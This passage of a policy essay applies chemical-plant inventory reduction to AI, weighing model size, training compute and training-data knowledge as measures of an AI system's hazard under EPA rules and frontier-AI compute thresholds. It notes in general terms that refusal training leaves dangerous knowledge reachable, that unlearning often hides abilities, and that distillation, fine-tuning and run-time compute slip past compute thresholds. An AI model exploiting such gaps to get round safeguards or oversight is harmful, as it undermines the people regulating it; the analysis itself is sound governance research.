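American law gives companies another reason to hold less. EPA's Risk Management Program applies to any site that has more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in a process. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the threshold at 10,000 pounds for MIC and for methyl mercaptan, 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 500 pounds for phosgene. An operator above the threshold must analyse its worst-case release, report its accident history, run prevention and emergency programmes, and file a plan with EPA. An operator below it has only a general legal duty to prevent accidental releases.

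Operators above the threshold can also reduce their obligations by cutting stock. EPA divides processes into three levels. Program 3, the strictest, covers much of the chemical industry. A process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest, only if it has had no accident with off-site consequences in the past five years and its worst-case release would not reach a school, hospital or other public place. A company that shrinks its worst-case zone until it no longer reaches the nearest school may therefore move to Program 1.

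Under these rules, a trivial cut counts as much as a large one if both bring the inventory below the threshold. An operator who goes from 11,000 pounds of MIC to 9,900 has reduced the hazard by a tenth and escaped the programme entirely. A company can also escape it by dividing its stock between sites. One site with 36,000 pounds of MIC is in the programme, but four separate sites with 9,000 pounds each are not. Dividing the stock among four adjacent tanks wouldn't work, because the regulations treat connected vessels, and vessels close enough for one release to involve them all, as a single process.

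Transport creates another gap, because the programme covers fixed sites and exempts "storage incident to transportation". The scope of that phrase is uncertain, and Holland & Knight note that EPA's 2026 proposal doesn't clarify it. Depending on how EPA reads the phrase, a company might move a chemical outside the programme by keeping it in parked rail cars instead of a tank, even though it would be just as dangerous to the neighbours.

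The evidence on whether companies cut their stocks to get below a threshold is weak. EPA counted 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023, a fall of about 7%. Some facilities may have left the register because they reduced their stocks, but others may have closed or switched to a different chemical, and the totals don't separate these cases.

### What the accident figures can show

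Over the same period, reportable accidents at these facilities fell from 147 a year to 81. The rate fell from about 12 accidents per 1,000 facilities to about 7, so the smaller number of facilities explains only a little of the decline. EPA concluded that many operators already had successful prevention programmes.

The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from smaller stocks. A facility that drops below the threshold leaves the register, so the figures omit its later accidents. A yearly count also gives a leak that injures one worker the same weight as one that empties a tank over a town, although reducing inventory is mainly meant to prevent the second.

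Accidents on the scale of Bhopal are too rare to show up in these figures. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes EPA's proposal, says in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that facilities in the programme have reported more than 2,800 incidents since 2004. In those incidents, 113 people died and 20,150 were injured, went to hospital or sought immediate medical help. Bhopal killed more than thirty times as many people almost at once. About 22 years of American accidents provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary leaks, but almost none about whether a catastrophe has become less likely or how bad one would now be.

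New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, require hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes. When EPA was revising its own rules in 2019, it found that accident rates in states and localities with such requirements were no lower than the national rate. It concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents.

This is evidence that requiring companies to study safer designs won't noticeably reduce the number of accidents. It is weaker evidence about the designs themselves, because a company can study an alternative and reject it, as the Institute plant's owners did several times. Places may also adopt strict rules because their plants are unusually dangerous, in which case an average accident rate could be an improvement. Comparing each place before and after its rules took effect would be more informative, but it would still measure how often accidents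 happen, while the upper-bound argument is about how large they can get.

### The duty to consider safer alternatives

EPA has twice adopted a national rule requiring companies to look for inherently safer designs, but no company has yet had to comply with either. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the agency first adopted the requirement in 2017 for makers of paper, chemicals, and petroleum and coal products, with deadlines in 2021 or 2022. It withdrew the requirement in December 2019, after a change of administration and before the deadlines.

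In March 2024, under another government, EPA brought the idea back in a stronger form. The 2024 rule has three parts:

1. Every Program 3 process in chemical manufacturing or in petroleum and coal products needs an evaluation of safer technologies and alternatives. The operator has to consider inherent measures as well as passive, active and procedural ones.
2. Some of these operators also have to assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. They are the ones within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in a process called alkylation, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
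3. The same operators have to put at least one practicable passive measure in place, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protects people about as well.

Even this rule doesn't require operators to reduce their inventories. An operator who found that a smaller tank was practicable could keep the large one and build a blast wall.

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to drop all three requirements for existing processes. Operators in any industry would have to evaluate safer alternatives only for new Program 3 processes. EPA estimates the whole proposal would save companies between $235 million and $242 million a year. The largest part, about $168 million, is the cost of the measures in the third requirement. The agency accepts that studying safer alternatives has value, but says it has no specific data to show that the 2024 requirements would reduce accidents.

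EPA also argues that these studies work best while a company is still designing a process, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The National Research Council agrees that this is the best time, because nobody has yet built the plant or promised customers a particular product. The history of the Institute plant, where successive owners kept the existing process, supports this view. But today's large stocks are at existing plants, and the proposal would require nothing new of those plants.

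The proposal has not yet replaced the 2024 rule. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, a briefing from another law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that the public comment period has closed and that a final rule is likely before the end of 2026. Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal on 24 September 2026. Unless EPA finalizes it first, operators will have to comply with the 2024 requirements by 10 May 2027.

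## What must a quantity do to count as an AI system's inventory?

EPA can set a threshold for MIC in pounds because everyone agrees on what to weigh. Anyone writing a similar rule for AI would first have to choose among parameters, training compute, knowledge and context length, and could easily choose wrong. Five features of a chemical stock make it worth cutting, and each gives a test for those four candidates.

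### Five tests

The main reason to cut a stock is that its size caps the worst release, even if every safeguard fails. In a type of home refrigerator that Hendershot describes, a complete leak would release as little as 120 grams of isobutane, a flammable gas. Kletz made the same point about Bhopal in an article quoted on Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. If the plant had used its methyl isocyanate as it made it, he wrote, the worst leak would have been "a few kilograms from a broken pipe".

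A quantity counts as an AI system's inventory if reducing it limits the worst possible harm, whatever else goes wrong. It isn't enough for the quantity to tend to rise with harm. Large chemical plants have more loading bays than small ones and can have bigger accidents, but removing a loading bay doesn't limit how big an accident can be.

The cap is useful only if someone can measure the quantity before an accident. Nobody is sure how much cyclohexane escaped at Flixborough, but an engineer could have calculated from the vessel drawings how much the plant would hold. AI developers mostly measure what a model can do by testing it, which shows only the abilities that testers managed to draw out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to add a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed or that appear later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI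 Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers often leave this margin out. A number that the designer knows in advance, such as a parameter count, meets the requirement better than a test score.

The task must also be possible with less of the quantity. Otherwise the only way to cut the hazard is to give up the product. Hendershot describes a European company that replaced a store of many tons of phosgene with a process that made the gas on demand, much as DuPont did with MIC. Another plant replaced a stirred tank with a reactor that mixed chlorine in more intensively. The new vessel was a third of the size, took a quarter of the time per batch and used half the chlorine. The designer of an AI system has to set the standard first, as the invoice firm did with its 99%, because a smaller system can do almost any task a little worse.

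The reduction has to last, or it is only a rule that people may stop following. An article from AIChE (2014) describes this as the difference between "don't" and "can't". Warning signs and written procedures are forms of "don't". So is a pistol that fires only when something enters the trigger guard, because that could be a jacket's drawstring instead of a finger. A pistol with an empty chamber and an uncocked hammer can't fire, but if there is a loaded magazine in the grip, the owner can make it ready in a second or so.

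Most AI safeguards are closer to forbidding harmful use than to making it impossible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to refuse harmful requests and screens their inputs and outputs. It acknowledges that this leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it. Developers can also try to delete an ability after training, which they call unlearning, but according to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), many of these methods hide the ability instead of removing it. Removal can be more or less permanent, since a chemical company can always build another tank. The test is how much time, money and skill it would take to restore what the designer removed.

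Finally, whatever the designer removes must not remain somewhere else. Hendershot mentions a company that stored ethylene oxide, which is toxic and flammable, in a large tank. The company built a new plant next to its supplier and received the chemical by pipeline, so it no longer needed the tank or the deliveries. The supplier may still have held a stock, so a fair count would have to include both sites. Similarly, a phone app might run a small model but forward difficult questions to a large one in a data centre. The phone holds less, but the system as a whole still has all the large model's abilities.

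### How AI researchers have used inherent safety

Researchers have been applying inherent safety to AI for at least ten years, mostly without looking for a quantity to cut. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, use the term much as chemical engineers do, and give the example of an airship designed without hydrogen. The AI hazard they have in mind is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the world. Suppose a model learns to diagnose pneumonia partly from the style of label one hospital puts on its X-rays. It will fail at other hospitals, and its users may not know why.

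They propose using models that people can read and understand, and leaving out input variables that have no causal link to the outcome. Explaining a complicated model afterwards doesn't count, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. They accept that a safer model may score lower on the usual accuracy tests. Both remedies do remove something from the system, but they make harmful mistakes less likely without limiting how bad a mistake can be. This is closer to simplifying a chemical plant than to reducing its inventory.

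Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a chemical plant to explain a general formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs indicate only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. In their example, a company can reduce the hazard by substituting less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. They define hazard by how severe and widespread it is, so holding smaller quantities of a chemical would also reduce it, but they don't mention this. When they turn to AI, they assign the hazards within a model mainly to alignment research, which tries to stop models from having harmful goals or behaving deceptively. Aligning a model in this way would not limit its size or knowledge.

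Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that it is a mistake to look for the hazard in the model alone. He follows the engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. He gives the example of software that predicts crime, where no measurement of the model would reveal the problem. Even if the developers remove every measurable bias from its predictions, a police force that already over-polices some neighbourhoods will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model.

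Dobbe wants designers to eliminate hazards as well as control them. His later *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's description of system safety, which covers identifying and controlling hazards, alongside Leveson's, which also includes eliminating them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart). They think the best defence is a system with no points of hazard, and that AI research pays too little attention to designing such systems. They class guardrails, benchmarks and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour as mostly work on components.

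This kind of work has been neglected, but some exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* borrows a ranking of safety measures from international standards bodies, which also put inherently safe design first. It treats filtering the training data as the measure closest to inherently safe design, but expresses doubt about how reliably filtering works. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also put eliminating hazards first, but they think the training data is too vast for developers to entirely design out knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further.

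### Proposals to minimise

A few authors have proposed minimising specifically. Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017), which he also calls the "Principle of Least Everything", concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. He assumes that in that situation a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, and concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later ones from destroying the world. He judges a plan by the thinking it requires of the AI, so a plan with few risky-looking actions may still be dangerous. This is close to Kletz's aim of a low inventory, but nobody has a way to measure dangerous thinking before it happens.

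More recent proposals concern AI agents, which act by using software tools such as email or a company database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent have only the capabilities its current task needs, and that any increase require explicit authorisation. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies this to the list of tools an agent can see. The agent gets a high-risk tool only when the task depends on it and someone has authorised its use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, lists any AI system with more permissions than its task needs as a hazard. This closely resembles Bhopal, where the plant stored tonnes of MIC that no process needed at the time.

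Permissions do well on several of the tests. An administrator can list them in advance, the task determines which ones are necessary, and an agent with no access to the payments system has no ordinary way to send money. But the administrator can restore a permission in seconds, so withdrawing it is more like making a rule against filling a tank than installing a smaller one. Withdrawing permissions is worth doing, but it leaves the model behind the agent as large and knowledgeable as before.

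### Four differences between a model and a tank

A tank holding 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate can leak no more than that. But a model isn't used up when it helps with a crime, so it can help with another, and anyone with its weights can copy them. No property of a single model can therefore limit the total harm the way a tank's contents do. A model's capability seems more like a poison's strength than its amount, so choosing a weaker model looks more like substitution than minimising.

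This objection is serious, but it still allows a cap on each use. If a model is far from being able to plan an attack on a power grid, a thousand copies probably can't plan one either, though repeated attempts or copies working together may succeed where a single attempt would fail. The cap test has to measure the worst that one use could do. The total then depends on how many copies are running and who has them.

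MIC does harm when it escapes, but a model can do harm while running where its owner intended. Kroll and colleagues stress that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks people with a fraudulent message. The model that writes the email has no access to the malicious content sent with it, so the request looks like any other.

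The chemical argument never covered harm from products in normal use either. Cutting the stock of MIC at Institute would not have made aldicarb less toxic to a farmer who breathed it in. Still, the case for holding less is stronger for AI in one respect. A tank can sit behind double walls, but an AI system has to send its answers out to be useful, so containment offers less protection.

The third difference is that capability may matter only past a threshold. A plant that cuts its stock from 90 tonnes to 70 reduces its worst release by more than a fifth. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 on some skill needed to make a weapon, and a model scoring below 60 is no help to a terrorist. Cutting the score from 90 to 70 then achieves nothing, but cutting it to 50 removes the danger. Developers seem to think this way when they set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards or a decision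 not to release a model. Yudkowsky's principle instead assumes that each increase in power adds some danger.

Chemical harm doesn't rise smoothly with the size of a leak either, since a leak too small to cross the fence doesn't harm the neighbours. If there is a threshold, cuts that stay above it may not reduce harm. Nobody knows exactly where it is, which seems a good reason to cut down to what the task needs instead of stopping at the first convenient size. Where the task itself needs a score of 70, minimising can't help.

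The last difference is the petrol problem, where the hazard and the useful function may be the same thing. According to the essay on phishing, the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. That is a good reason not to expect a safe all-purpose writing assistant, but it doesn't apply to the invoice firm, whose model only has to return the name of a department.

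The problem returns when one model has to serve everybody. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that serves both toxicologists and schoolchildren must either build two models or leave the hazardous knowledge in the one they share. Minimising therefore suits narrow tasks best and becomes harder as a system has to do more.

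### The scorecard

The most important test is whether the quantity limits the worst harm, because there is little point in cutting one that doesn't, however easy it is to measure. A weak result on another test may be tolerable if the designer can make up for it. For example, a removal that someone could reverse is less worrying if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

| Candidate | Caps the worst harm from one use? | Measurable before an accident? | Can the task be done with less? | Does the removal last? | Does nothing remain elsewhere? |
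|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | | | | | |
| Training compute | | | | | |
| What the model knows | | | | | |
| Context length | | | | | |

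## Is the inventory model size or training compute?

A model's parameters look like the chemical stored in a plant's tank. They sit in a file, the developer knows exactly how many there are, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Training compute looks less like an inventory because the computation is finished before anyone uses the model, but it is the quantity lawmakers chose to regulate.

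### What parameters store

A model's weights store some information about its training text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, divides the parameters into those that hold particular facts, such as names and dates, those that carry out procedures, such as reasoning, and those that handle the language itself. This division is theoretical, and a developer can't separate the weights in a file into these three groups.

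The total amount a model memorises is easier to measure with data that has no pattern. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" correctly may have memorised the sum or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training small models on random sequences, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves.

1. Each sequence had 64 symbols, and each symbol came at random from a set of 2,048. Picking one symbol out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits of information.
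2. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits a person with access to the model would still need to write a sequence down. A model that has memorised the sequence predicts every symbol, so the person needs hardly any. The saving is the amount the model stores about that sequence.
3. They added up the savings over all the sequences, then repeated the training with more and more of them.

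The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 of the random sequences, and giving it more sequences did not increase that amount.

This is probably a slight underestimate, since training may not find the best way to pack the weights. But *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which used made-up facts, found only about 2 bits per parameter. Both experiments used simplified data, so 2 to 4 bits is a rough guide for commercial models.

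At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its file takes up 32 gigabytes at full precision (32 bits per parameter), so the storage capacity is about a ninth of the file size. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which they put at around 7 terabytes of text. That seems too low, because an English token averages about four characters, so 15 trillion would take some 60 terabytes. Even if 7 terabytes is right, the model can store only about 0.05% of its training text.

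A model that small therefore can't keep a copy of its training text. Morris and colleagues found that when real text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual passages and learns patterns that apply to many of them.

### How tight is the limit?

The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, just as a tank's volume limits how much it can hold. Morris and colleagues show that a model can't memorise more information about its data than the model itself contains. But this limit is far too high to be useful.

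Suppose a dangerous procedure fills a one-megabyte text file, which is 8 million bits, or about the length of a long book. To be sure that a model had no room for the text, a designer would have to keep the model below about 2.2 million parameters, or fewer if the text compressed well. That is less than a three-thousandth of the size of the model above, and too small to be useful as a general assistant. According to *Physics of Language Models*, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

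In practice, a model spreads its capacity over whatever appears most often in its training text rather than filling it with one dangerous book, so a smaller model loses obscure facts first. Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about the year a bridge or museum opened, and others were about a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

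Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores for knowledge of obscure facts. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, so smaller models do hold less of this knowledge.

The parameter count can still mislead, for two reasons. One is that a developer can lower the numerical precision, rounding each weight to fewer digits so that the file takes up less space. In the Morris experiments, halving the precision from 32 bits to 16 cut capacity only from 3.83 bits per parameter to 3.51. *Physics of Language Models* reports no loss at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The 8-billion-parameter file could thus shrink from 32 gigabytes to 8 with perhaps a tenth of its capacity gone, but at 4 gigabytes it would lose about two-thirds, with no change in the parameter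 count.

The other is a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the model into sub-networks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less computation to run. The developer can then quote either the total number of parameters or the much smaller number active at any moment.

Total parameters are a better measure of a model's knowledge than active parameters. Counting only the active ones would be like counting the MIC in the pipes at Institute but not in the tanks. *Physics of Language Models* describes models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but had only 1.3 times less capacity than ordinary models of the same total size. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model with 88 billion active would store about as much as an ordinary model with 770 billion. In Li's results for 41 commercial-style models, total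 parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, and active parameters explained 41%.

### More ability from fewer parameters

Skills behave differently from facts. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective number of parameters is the number a standard reference model would need to match its score. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

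Building a reference model at every size would cost too much, so the researchers trained a series of small ones, from about 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve for how prediction errors fall as a model's size and training text grow, and another for how test scores rise as those errors fall. They can then use the two curves in reverse to convert a test score into an effective size.

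One of the paper's examples compares Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, with MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months later. The newer model did as well or better with 35% of the parameters. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

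At a doubling every 3.5 months, ability per parameter grows nearly elevenfold in a year. If a regulator had limited models to 10 billion parameters to keep out an ability that then needed 100 billion, the limit would have stopped working about a year later.

That rate is uncertain. The researchers say it depends on the tests and reference models they chose, and they used only five tests, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Developers may also train towards well-known tests. The researchers make the MiniCPM models, so they have an interest in showing that small models are catching up. But even if the true rate were half as fast, a fixed size limit would soon stop limiting skill.

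Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After adjusting for size, Li found that scores on obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that estimate is right, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 1.8 at the upper end of the error range. But on a test of graduate-level science questions that rewards reasoning, models of the same size gained about 2 points a month.

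Li presents this as a refutation of the Densing Law for facts. Xiao and colleagues follow the best model at each date, while Li averages over all models, so the two analyses don't measure quite the same thing. Li's paper is also a single-author preprint. Still, the mismatch doesn't easily explain the difference between an elevenfold gain and a 1.3-fold gain. We would also expect a difference, because a better training method can teach a model to reason with fewer weights, but nobody can work out from general principles when a particular museum opened.

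So a smaller model has less room for obscure facts, and its size says little about its skills.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The compute for a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. A common approximation, which Xiao and colleagues use, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A model trained on the same text would need about 110 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26.

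Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about a thousand A100s a year. Renting newer chips for it would cost roughly $7 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $70 million. Heim and Koessler call the rental price they use optimistic, and their figures exclude staff and experiments.

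Heim and Koessler give several reasons why compute suits a regulator:

- A developer can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. An ability test has to wait until there is a model to test.
- It is a single number, and fairly cheap to calculate.
- A company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its training data.
- For a given method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, so dodging the rule has a price.
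- It rises with cost, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

Scaling laws link training compute to capability. They are measured patterns showing that models predict text better as developers increase training compute, and models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks too. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. During that period, the most dangerous models were likely to be among those trained with the most compute.

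### The thresholds and what they trigger

Heim and Koessler set out the duties under the European Union's AI Act. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, compares California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).

| Law | Training compute | What follows |
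|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model and its developer has transparency duties, with more for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. |
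| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Much the same, with some duties of its own. |

Like EPA's threshold quantities, these limits trigger paperwork and safety requirements but don't prohibit developers from exceeding them. However, EPA sets a separate threshold for each substance, while a FLOP counts the same whether the model is trained on poetry or virology papers.

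The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to close an obvious gap by covering distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it applied to models above 10^26 operations and to models that a developer distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version brought some key definitions into line with California's. Cooley reports that it dropped the distillation clause and the condition that a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute.

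A distilled student now counts in New York only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, and most will use far less. The 8-billion-parameter model above used less than a hundredth of that, and would have used about the same amount if a far larger teacher had written all its training text. The EU's count is a little broader. One of the Act's recitals, as Heim and Koessler quote it, includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, which by its wording would cover the compute a teacher uses to write a student's training text. The recital does not add the compute used to train the teacher.

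New York also changed how it identifies the companies with the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state now uses their revenue instead of their spending on compute. That makes sense for deciding who can afford to meet the duties, but revenue is an even less direct measure of the hazard.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. These are middle estimates from April 2025, and growth in compute could slow. If they are roughly right, regulators will have to either evaluate a great many models or raise the threshold, which would exempt models that seemed worrying when the law passed.

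### The same ability for less compute

Better methods weaken the link between training compute and capability. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so a method that gets the same skill from half the parameters and the same amount of text also needs about half the compute.

The effect varies greatly by ability. If the density figures carried over fully to compute, the compute needed for a given score in reasoning or programming would fall nearly elevenfold in one year and over a hundredfold in two. On Li's point estimate for obscure facts, it would fall by a factor of only 1.6 in two years. The elevenfold figure is probably too high for compute, because developers often train small models on more text per parameter. A regulator who wants to lower a threshold in step with progress therefore has no single rate to use.

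Developers can also improve a model after the main training run with little extra compute. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It typically takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, according to Heim and Koessler, though the largest case they knew of for a language model took about 14%. They cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26, though its official compute total would be almost unchanged.

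Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the training compute count, because downstream companies fine-tune the same model many times and each would have to measure and report again. The EU chose to include fine-tuning. Neither rule reflects the capability it adds, because that gain is out of proportion to the compute used.

### Compute at run time

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it use more computation on each question. The model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program or person picks the best.

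Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and checking whether the program works is easy. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, with no change to the model. Repeated attempts help little where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they don't help at all if the model's chance of success is zero.

Philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens regulation by training compute, since users could raise a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it. The extra compute can look trivial next to training. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 110 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Using 100,000 times as much compute would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 20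 hours on a single A100 at full speed, while training the model took a thousand chips running for a year.

Ord points out that gains from extra run-time compute level off, and that researchers need a good deal of time to get past such a plateau. A model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) might make little use of 100,000 times its usual run-time compute.

Li's results also suggest that longer reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored weakly, but not facts it never stored. In 30 pairs of models, where one of each pair reasoned at length before answering, the extra reasoning raised scores on factual questions by only 2.3 percentage points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure.

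Counting run-time compute in the threshold would not be easy. Ord notes that the total would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, so the same model could be legal for a casual user but regulated for someone who runs it for longer. He suggests that adding a second, smaller threshold alongside 10^26 might make the approach workable.

### A filter or a limit?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argued against them in a 2024 paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

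Heim and Koessler, who replied to her the same year, concede much of this and call compute a "very crude proxy". Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but these correlations are all loose. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Some models trained with a lot of compute will be harmless, and some trained with little, such as specialised models, could be dangerous.

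Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter can be crude. The EU's Digital Services Act uses 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Similarly, training compute would identify the models worth a closer look, and tests of their abilities would then determine which precautions each one needs. Models below the threshold would still be subject to ordinary law. Heim and Koessler see methods that get more ability from the same compute as natural progress rather than evasion, and expect regulators to update the thresholds.

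Whether a developer is evading the rule matters to a court, but not to anyone the model harms. Still, the defence seems right about filters, which can be useful as long as dangerous models are much more common above the line than below it.

Later work has mostly strengthened the worry about systems that fall below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos defend thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they treat run-time compute, distillation and the reuse of existing models as loopholes. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) summed up the emerging position that training-compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening, but a regime can't rely on them alone. It also calls for run-time rules covering monitoring, verification and enforcement, and says that the people who design the technical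 tools and the people who propose the rules rarely engage with each other's work.

Hooker and her critics now agree that a regulator can't judge how dangerous a model is from compute alone. They disagree about whether compute is good enough for deciding which models to examine. On the evidence so far it probably is, at least for the most expensive models.

A designer choosing the smallest sufficient system needs a measure that caps the possible harm, which a good filter doesn't have to do. Training compute is rather like the Institute plant's yearly output of MIC. A plant with higher output will often have more MIC in its tank, but the amount in the tank determines how much can leak.

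### Scoring the two

Here are the first two rows of the scorecard.

| Candidate | Caps the worst harm from one use? | Measurable before an accident? | Can the task be done with less? | Does the removal last? | Does nothing remain elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Only where the harm needs obscure facts | Yes | Often, and increasingly | Partly | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes, even before training | Often, and increasingly | No | No |

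An honest developer can measure both model size and training compute well, but outsiders find it harder. Li estimates the size of closed models from how much the models know, but the true figure could be about three times larger or smaller. Refusals distort the estimate further. Li's estimate for one recent version of Anthropic's Claude Opus was about 236 billion parameters, down from 1.3 trillion two versions earlier, and Li thinks this is because the newer model declines to answer more often.

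Many tasks need a smaller model and less training compute than they did a year ago. The exception is work that depends on rare facts, where Li finds that only more parameters help, unless the system can look the facts up.

Nobody can add 100 billion parameters to a small model by changing a setting, so its size is a better safeguard than a rule against filling a tank. But fine-tuning can improve its skills with a small fraction of the original compute, and users can download a larger open-weight model if one is available. A low training compute total gives even less assurance, because it counts only the compute the developer used and doesn't limit how much users add at run time.

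Model size and training compute both fail the last test for similar reasons. The small model's owner may still have the large one and may route hard questions to it. If the small model was distilled from a teacher model, its compute total omits the teacher's training.

Model size is the better match for inventory because it at least partly meets the first test. But a designer who cuts parameters can't choose which facts the model loses. According to Li, whether a model knows a fact depends mostly on how often that fact appears in text. Shrinking a model would therefore remove the opening dates of minor bridges along with any obscure details of making a poison, but it would probably leave a dangerous recipe that thousands of web pages repeat.

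## Is the inventory what the model knows?

Developers have much more control over what a model knows if they edit its training text than if they only shrink the model, because a model learns a dangerous procedure mostly from documents that describe it. Removing those documents before training leaves the model little to learn the procedure from.

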